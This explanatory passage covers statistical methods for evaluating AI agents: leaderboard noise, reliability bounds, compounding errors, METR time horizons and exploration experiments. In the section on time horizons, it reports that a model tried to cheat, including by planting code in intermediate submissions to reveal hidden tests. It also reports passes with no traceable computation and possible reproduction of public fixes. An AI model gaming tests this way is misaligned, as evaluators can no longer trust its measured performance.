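When two agents attempt the same tasks, differences in task difficulty partly cancel in the comparison. If a new prompt raises the refund agent's success rate by 5 points on both kinds of request, the between-task part of the error cancels completely. With 50 requests, the standard error of the measured gain is 2.6 points for ten runs per request and 0.8 for a hundred, so extra runs are worthwhile here.

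A real change usually helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after fine-tuning on 104 simulated banking support tasks. The average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but 28 tasks had a lower success rate afterward. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test to judge such mixed results. The test counts only the tasks whose result changed and measures whether the gains outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain. For example, if ten tasks start succeeding every time under a new prompt and five stop doing so, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

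Leaderboards usually rank agents without such tests. A forum post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks and at least five attempts at each. In the ranking, 24 of 25 pairs of adjacent agents were too close to separate. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would have halved the intervals' width and made many of these gaps look real.

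The leaderboard needs more tasks, and more runs would help little. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance in single-run results that comes from real differences rather than chance, was between 0.5 and 0.8. If this share is r for one run, it is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) for the average of n runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) treats the number of runs as sufficient when this share reaches 0.8. Even at the low end of the range, where r is 0.5, that takes four runs, fewer than the leaderboard already has.

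Close ranks are a common problem, according to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), but larger differences can be reliable. *TraceDance* (2026) resampled its 107 small benchmarks many times and reranked nine models each time. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the resamples. The next four models traded places among themselves, as did the last four. Publishing these three groups would be more honest than nine separate ranks.

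Chance can also affect rankings by consistency. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks and found that pass^5 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, a spread of 44 points. To estimate how much of this spread could be chance, the study simulated 19 models with identical true values. The best and worst still differed by about 7 points, or somewhat more if related tasks succeed or fail together. The real models therefore do differ in consistency, although a 3-point gap between two of them may be due to chance. On pass@5, the real models spanned only 7 points. A similar calculation gives a spread of about 5 points from chance alone, so much of that ranking could be luck.

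More tasks may not help much if the claim is about a model rather than a complete agent. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliably 22 benchmarks rank agents, on a scale where 1 means a ranking without noise. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Ties on Terminal-Bench are compatible with these scores, because a ranking can separate strong agents from weak ones without separating neighbours. Rankings of models apart from their scaffolds scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise these scores by at most about 0.1, because the benchmarks covered too few scaffolds. For ranking models across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues estimate that dividing the same number of tasks among nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the score from 0.44 to 0.75.

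### Showing that failures are rare

An agent that passes every test can still be unreliable. As Milletarì and Kundu note, the usual formula gives a perfect record a standard error of zero, even though the true success rate may be well below 100%. Five successes in five runs of the same request show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate for that request is above 55%.

Let q be the chance that a run fails. If runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

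(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the number of runs needed rises to about 4,700. The agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

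The 3,000 runs must also use different requests. Suppose the refund agent always fails on 2% of requests, such as those with an unusual combination of tickets, and never fails on the rest. If the airline draws 50 requests at random and runs the agent 60 times on each, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 comes from that 2% and all 3,000 runs succeed. For a claim about customers in general, this test counts as 50 successes, which by the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

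The airline's limit of one payment to an impostor in 365,000 requests is far harder to establish. It would take about 1.1 million requests without such a payment, or three years at a thousand requests a day. The provider could well retire the model before the airline finished the test.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software, such as flight controls, must have. By the rule of three, showing that software fails at most once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and testing cannot establish independence to the required precision either.

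Their conclusion allows for other kinds of evidence. Aviation engineers can inspect the code of a flight control system and prove some of its properties mathematically. Nobody can yet do this for the billions of weights in a large language model, but the airline can do it for parts of the scaffold, such as the code that blocks payments to a stranger's account. It then needs far less evidence about the model.

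### What more runs do not repair

These calculations assume that the test marks each run correctly. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent scores about 95% however often it runs, and the errors look like a consistent weakness in the agent. This is a practical concern, since nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks had faults.

Grading software makes mistakes too. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark's own grading code on five models' saved outputs for tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*. Of each model's 15 to 24 recorded passes, two to nine were graded as failures the second time, while one or two of its recorded failures were graded as passes.

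Some failures have nothing to do with the model. A test server may crash, or the account that pays for the model may run out of credit. Sediqin and colleagues exclude such runs when they measure how stable an agent is. An airline should also exclude them when it compares models, but include them when it estimates how customers will fare. This choice can decide whether an agent meets a high reliability target, since an agent that loses one run in 500 to outages cannot reach a success rate of 99.9%.

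Conditions can also change between test sessions. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks, its result varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25% of them. In a second set of five runs on 50 of the same tasks, its result varied on 46%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, so the service or the test environment may have changed. Runs spread over several weeks would reveal more of this variation than the same number of runs in one afternoon.

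A model may also have access to the answers. SWE-bench Verified uses real issues whose fixes are public, so a model could reproduce a fix from its training data or find it online during a run. Reruns can't expose this, because a model with access to the answer will tend to succeed every time. Even a program that blindly repeats one successful trajectory could have a perfect pass^k. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* explains that such a program can pass a benchmark where nothing changes between attempts.

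Sediqin and colleagues looked for such cases by tracing where each correct answer came from. They found no traceable computation behind 1 of 22 passes by Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can sometimes work out a value without running code, so a pass of this kind is not necessarily cheating. It is still poor evidence that the agent would succeed on a similar task with a different answer.

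Finally, the test tasks may not resemble the real ones. If three quarters of the airline's real requests are hard, but it tests the agent on equal numbers of hard and easy ones, the agent's score will settle at 50% instead of 35%. More runs will make the airline more confident in the wrong figure. Drawing test cases at random from past requests fixes the proportions, but only while customers keep asking for the same things. Impostors in particular will adapt to the agent by inventing tricks that don't appear in past requests.

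## How errors add up over many steps

Suppose the refund agent gets each action right 99% of the time. If a request takes ten actions and any mistake spoils the result, the agent handles about 90% of such requests correctly. If a disrupted group booking takes a hundred actions, the agent handles it correctly only about 37% of the time. The agent is just as accurate at each action, but it has more chances to fail in the longer task.

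### The compounding argument

Let p be the step accuracy, the chance that an agent carries out a single step correctly. The simplest model assumes that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent of each other, and that the agent never recovers from an error. A task of t steps then succeeds with probability

P(t) = pᵗ

The horizon length H is the task length at which this probability falls to a chosen level s. Setting pᵗ = s and taking logarithms gives

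H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If an airline needs 99% of tasks to succeed, it can give that agent only one-step tasks. For 99.9% of ten-step requests to succeed, the agent can make only one error in 10,000 steps.

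In a 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this arithmetic with each token as a step, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that if every token has a fixed chance of taking the answer off course, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. If that chance is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course 37% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that small improvements can be very valuable. When step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is approximately 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step to the horizon, but raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps. Scores on a benchmark of short tasks can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a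 model can finish keeps doubling.

The two conclusions are compatible because a model can improve very quickly and still be unable to meet a strict reliability requirement on a long task. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes every horizon about ten times longer, but the 99% horizon grows only from one step to about ten.

### Where the assumptions fail

Accuracy is rarely the same at every step, because some steps are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets nine of the ten steps in a refund right 99.9% of the time, but reads the fare rules correctly only 90% of the time. It completes the whole request 89% of the time. Making the nine easy steps perfect would raise this only to 90%, but raising the hard step's accuracy to 99% would raise it to 98%. An airline should find out which step fails most often before it tries to improve the agent as a whole.

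Longer tasks also don't always contain more difficult steps. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks that would each take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. They gave partial credit for completed subtasks. The average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software engineering tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. One possible reason is that a document task that takes a person two hours may take an agent only a few tool calls.

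Errors aren't independent either. An agent that misreads the fare rules early on will probably make more mistakes because of it. Suppose an agent is confused in 10% of runs and gets a tenth of its steps wrong in those runs, but makes no errors in the other 90%. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts a 50% success rate on a 69-step task. The true rate is 90%, because almost all the confused runs fail and all the others succeed.

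If the average step accuracy stays the same, correlated errors make reliability fall more slowly as tasks get longer, as in this example. Khanal and colleagues expect them to make it fall faster, but reliability falls faster than the formula predicts only if the error rate rises during a run.

Agents recover from some errors. If an agent has a step accuracy of p and repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage, its effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). With a step accuracy of 99% and nine in ten errors repaired, the effective error rate is 0.1%, and the 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. Error messages and other outside feedback can make repairs easier. But repairs take extra steps that can also go wrong, and some errors can't be undone, such as a payment to an impostor.

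These objections are especially strong against LeCun's version. Many different words can continue a correct answer, so an unexpected token is often not an error. A model that reasons in writing can also write down a wrong idea, notice the problem and drop it. The formula is more useful for actions that can't be undone, as long as a tester measures their accuracy under the conditions in which the agent will take them.

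### Time horizons and half-lives

Real tasks rarely have a clear number of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this approach and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. It attributed the growth partly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

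METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can grade them automatically. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, the last stage is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. The fitted curve can be written as

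P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Joining short tasks together doesn't make a long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, a day's worth of refund requests is many short tasks, while sorting out one complicated booking may be a long one.

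Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, known as a constant hazard. Its success rate is

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

so that it halves every time the task grows by h minutes. This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps. Ord found that it fitted METR's original data well and suggested an explanation: longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Ord left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of tasks.

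If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth. For GPT-5, METR published horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform*. Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, so GPT-5 failed more often on fairly short tasks than it would under a constant hazard.

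The two curves also differ at the extremes. Extending METR's two figures along its own type of curve gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, compared with 2 minutes under a constant hazard. On eight-hour tasks, METR's type of curve predicts a 27% success rate, and a constant hazard predicts 9%. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably. An airline that needs 99% reliability shouldn't use either formula to calculate what it can delegate from a 50% horizon.

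A half-life also describes individual tasks poorly. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Whether GPT-5 fails near its horizon therefore depends mostly on the task, and rerunning it would not help with the third it always failed.

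A mixture of tasks like this can still produce a smooth curve. When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the average success rate can fall quickly at first and more slowly later, even if each task has its own constant hazard. The overall decay rate of a mixed sample of radioactive isotopes slows in a similar way, because the fast-decaying isotopes disappear first. Ord's half-life is better seen as a summary of a set of tasks than as a property of the agent.

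METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and the resulting horizons predicted held-out results better. On this curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

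The nearly flat difficulty curve is also evidence against a constant hazard. Under Ord's model, an agent that completes half of the 30-minute tasks should complete about 95% of the 2-minute ones, but a nearly flat curve implies a much smaller difference.

#### How far the measurements now reach

METR has since measured horizons much longer than GPT-5's. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks, and their human times are more often estimated than measured. METR (2026) describes a revision that increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May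 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating makes the measured horizon more uncertain. METR (2026) detected more cheating attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one case, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

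The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. The trend is therefore better established than any particular horizon, but decisions about what to delegate depend on the horizon.

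*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When models designed new evaluations, METR staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 came closer to the required standard than models from a year earlier.

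Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with OpenAI's estimate from its own internal work, which would be about 12 minutes by Naam's ratio. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because the 26.7 hours is Naam's projection from a general index of AI capability, not a METR measurement. A shorter horizon on everyday work is still plausible, since METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and OpenAI also reported weaker results on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

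### A task where the plan is given

Time horizons show that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but not why. An agent may not know what to do, or it may know and still make a mistake. Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding on the steps and their order) from execution (carrying them out). They designed a task that supplies the plan and the necessary knowledge, so the agent only has to execute.

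The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both is 57. The model is therefore given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary). The experiment starts with one word per turn and an instruction to answer without writing out any reasoning.

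Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, on 100 sequences each. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of error-free sequences fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller models had all the knowledge they needed.

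The first turn is a little easier than the others because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. Near-perfect accuracy on that turn doesn't show that the model can add. So Sinha and colleagues tested the parts separately and found that models were almost perfect at looking up values and at adding pairs of numbers, even over many turns. Keeping a running total of numbers given directly was harder, and accuracy declined slowly. The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while also looking up new values.

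How the work was divided into turns also mattered. Under the compounding formula, a hundred additions should be equally hard in a hundred turns or in ten. In practice, Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn and badly in between. Step accuracy measured with one arrangement can therefore be misleading for another. The airline still has to test its agent on complete refunds, even if it has tested single database calls.

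### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the sequences grew longer. A longer context might make the task harder whatever it contains, or the model might be more likely to make mistakes when the context includes its own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning.

One experiment separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by replacing the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. Every history had the same number of turns, so length could not explain differences in accuracy between them. With error-free histories, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. As the share of errors increased, accuracy fell further.

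Length alone had little effect on the larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they became less accurate when the history contained errors. This is probably because the models learned to continue text in the way that fits it best, so a context full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely. The same tendency lets a model learn from worked examples in its prompt.

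Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first error, since there are no earlier errors to influence it. The share of sequences without any error depends only on when the first one occurs, so something else must have caused Qwen3-32B's share to fall below 50% within 15 turns. Self-conditioning matters after the first error, in tasks where a single mistake doesn't always cause failure. If the refund agent looks up the wrong booking, it can usually start again, but the mistaken lookup and the conclusions it drew stay in its context and make recovery less likely.

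#### What reasoning changes

The results were different for models trained to reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every past answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns from the context, so the model can consider each turn afresh. They inspected the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

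Telling Gemma3, an ordinary model, to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) did not remove the effect. This result is less certain than the others because the injected errors had to come with invented reasoning that led to them. Asking Gemma3 to recheck the total at every turn helped at first but soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new errors when asked to do the same check.

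Removing older turns from the context worked better. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when it saw only the most recent turns. This method suits a running total because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. If a refund agent's early turns were removed, it might lose the result of the identity check, so its scaffold would have to keep such facts while removing failed attempts. Majority voting among several answers at each turn helped only slightly here, although it can help much more in tasks that divide into small, separately checkable steps.

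Reasoning also let models do much more work in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model based on it, managed more than 100. Sinha and colleagues searched for the most additions each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below shows the error rate that would produce this result if errors were constant and independent.

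| Model | Longest execution | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as Claude Sonnet 4, although their step accuracies differ by only about 0.04 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues predicted this effect from the formula. The exact lengths are uncertain because the frontier models made only 20 to 50 attempts at each length. With 20 attempts and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 9 percentage points. GPT-5's lead is too large for this to matter much, but the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 could easily be due to chance.

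Another limitation is that a model could, in principle, learn to add many numbers in a list in parallel instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, where each product generally depends on the one before. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices correctly, but with reasoning the models managed substantially longer chains. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so these lengths are not limits on what current models can do.

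#### Evidence from more realistic tasks

Keeping a running total is much simpler than processing a refund, and a model that does it well may still do badly on other tasks. Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in other researchers' annotated records of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% in the text game ALFWorld. In one case, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products.

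These percentages are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. An agent may repeat a mistake because its earlier attempt misled it, or because it still can't find an alternative. Distinguishing the two would require a comparison with the same agent given a corrected history, which the annotated records don't include.

In their 2026 experiment with ten models, Khanal and colleagues looked for a related problem they call meltdown, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and may loop, contradict itself or invent tool results. The meltdown rate reached 19% among the strongest models, and the researchers attribute this to those models' more ambitious strategies.

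The detection method makes this figure hard to interpret. It flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses over five steps. An agent stuck repeating the same search would show no variety, so the method would miss this common kind of loop. It could also flag a refund agent that is working properly, if the agent makes several booking searches and then checks the policy, calculates the amount and issues the payment. The experiment supports the idea that some long runs go wrong and don't recover, but it doesn't show that earlier errors caused the later ones.

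### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The difference between planning and execution was also central to an argument about whether models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their success rate fell to zero.

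The Apple researchers saw this collapse as a sign of a fundamental limit in the models' reasoning. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse, even though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much, and the researchers concluded that the models had trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

A model with a constant error rate can also appear to lose its ability suddenly when its success rate is plotted against the size of a puzzle. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task. With a step accuracy of 99.9%, the chance of a perfect solution is 88% for 7 disks (127 moves), 36% for 10 disks (1,023 moves) and 2% for 12 disks (4,095 moves).

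Alex Lawsen's short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with the help of Anthropic's Claude, argued that some of the puzzles required more output than the models could produce and that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the solution to a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they could write one. The solution has 32,767 moves, but the program needs only a few lines.

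The program shows that a model can produce the method without being able to write out every move correctly. It is weaker evidence that the model can plan, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and its training data probably included many solutions. A model could reproduce one from memory and still be unable to find a plan for an unfamiliar puzzle.

Sinha and colleagues agree with the critics of Apple's interpretation. They argue that the models must have known the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves before making an error. Their running-total experiment supports this explanation, because models failed on long sequences even when they were given every step of the plan. If the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, that would also explain why supplying it made little difference.

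But execution errors don't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than about five in the river-crossing puzzle, and it failed even a version that can be solved in 11 moves. A small chance of error at each move should rarely cause failure in so short a puzzle. The model probably had trouble finding the right moves, perhaps because the river-crossing puzzle is less common in its training data.

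The disagreement is partly about words, since Apple's researchers count following a long procedure as reasoning and Sinha and colleagues do not. The distinction still matters in practice because execution errors and bad plans need different fixes. Execution errors can often be avoided by giving the repetitive work to ordinary software, and researchers have also completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves by dividing it among many model calls. Neither method corrects a bad plan. If the refund agent chooses the wrong compensation rule, a program that applies the rule correctly will still calculate the wrong amount.

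## Experiments on choices under uncertainty

An agent that carries out every step correctly can still choose badly when it doesn't know which action is best. Suppose the refund agent often needs a missing document from a customer and can ask for it by email or by text message. Nobody has told the agent which works better, so it has to try both, and the requests it sends by the worse method are less likely to get a reply.

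Researchers study choices under uncertainty in artificial problems small enough for a computer to calculate the best possible policy. A tester can then measure how far even the top agent falls short of that policy and find which decision was wrong. The tester can also give an agent credit for a good decision that happened to turn out badly. A leaderboard only ranks agents against each other, so it can miss a weakness they all share.

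### Exploration, exploitation and regret

The simplest of these problems is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses one of several options. Each option gives a random reward with a fixed average unknown to the agent, which sees only the reward of the option it chose. Exploration means trying options to learn about them, and exploitation means choosing the one that has done best so far. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) lists online recommendations and adaptive scientific experiments among the problem's real uses.

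Regret is the reward an agent loses over a whole run compared with always choosing the best option:

R_T = Tμ* − Σ μ(aₜ)

Here T is the number of choices, μ* is the average reward of the best option, and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the option chosen at step t.

Suppose 60% of customers answer a text message and 40% answer an email. A greedy agent tries each once and from then on uses whichever has the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the text gets no answer and the email gets one. The average for texts is then zero and the average for emails stays above zero, so the agent never sends another text. On average, it gets 0.2 fewer replies per request than it would by texting, or about 2,000 fewer over 10,000 requests.

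The average reward barely shows this failure. If the agent settled on texts in half of its runs, its average over many runs would be 0.568 replies per request instead of 0.6. In a single run of 100 requests, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.05. Testers therefore also look at the agent's choices, for example to see whether it ever goes back to the best option.

A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) avoids the trap. At each step, it chooses the option with the highest value of

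average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices made so far and n is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. The second term is a bonus for options with few trials. In the unlucky case above, it makes the agent try a text again by the seventh choice at the latest, even if customers answer every email.

### Do models explore?

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button paid off 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. In five of ten runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. A greedy algorithm failed this way in 48% of runs, and the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm in 2%.

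GPT-4's median reward was higher than UCB's because in some runs it found the best button early and kept choosing it. But in a longer test of 500 rounds, GPT-4 earned clearly less than the standard algorithms. The only set-up that worked well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, written reasoning and a software-calculated summary of each button's average reward.

Those models are long out of date, but *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in Google's openly available Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Given ten options and 50 steps, the two larger models tried 6.5 of the options on average, and the smallest tried four. The smallest also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if its reward was low. The largest mostly avoided this but was still greedy.

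Schmied and colleagues then tested whether the largest model failed because it didn't know what to do. They told it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values for its own situation and act on them. Its calculations identified the right option 87% of the time. When they did, the model still chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the options it had already tried. This failure to take an action the model has correctly worked out is called the knowing-doing gap.

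Requiring the model to try every option once at the start reduced its regret almost to UCB's level. The model could use information about the options well enough but did not collect it unprompted. If the list of options is short, a scaffold can enforce this requirement in code without retraining the model.

#### Newer models

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on problems with more options than they can try. In one, the model looks for the highest point on a hidden curve and learns the height at one point per turn. The curve has seven low hills and one high, narrow one. With 48 turns, GPT-5 reached 72% of the maximum height on average. A program of a few lines reached 97% by spending most of its turns on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point it had found.

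In another problem, the model explores a tree in which some branches are traps that start well but lead nowhere. GPT-5 scored 63% and the simple program 96%. The gap was smaller on a logic puzzle, where GPT-5 scored 78% and the program 84%. These comparisons favour the programs somewhat, because the people who designed the traps also chose the programs' settings.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in these tests, so the results don't show what it could do with more. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored lower with medium reasoning than with minimal on all three problems. Extra turns helped the models less than they helped the simple programs.

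On the tree problem, GPT-5's score rose from 63% in one long run to 94% when it made four separate attempts of 12 turns each and kept the best result. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting the turns cannot beat the best possible single run, since one long run could make all the same queries. The gain therefore indicates that GPT-5 used its turns poorly in the single run. On the other two problems, making four attempts had little effect on its score.

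The models in these tests committed too early. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) found that more recent models can go wrong in either direction when measurements are noisy. Their agents search 160,000 imaginary proteins for a valuable one, with 60 measurements in 15 rounds. A measurement is typically off by about 7%, so a high reading may be luck. Measuring the same protein again reduces that risk but uses up a chance to try a new one.

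For comparison, Karim and Keon wrote a simple rule that re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses the remaining tests on small changes to it. The table gives results on a computer-generated set of proteins, where the search starts from a protein with a value of 6.87 and the best one has a value of 8.76.

| | Measurements spent on re-tests | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
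| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |

Every model did slightly worse than the rule. However, Karim and Keon gave the rule an advantage by choosing its number of re-tests afterwards to suit the data. The differences were larger with data from a real protein, which they disguised so that no model could answer from memory. On this data, DeepSeek V3.1 finished at 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1.12 and the rule at 6.09. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 6.36, but its lead over the rule could be due to chance.

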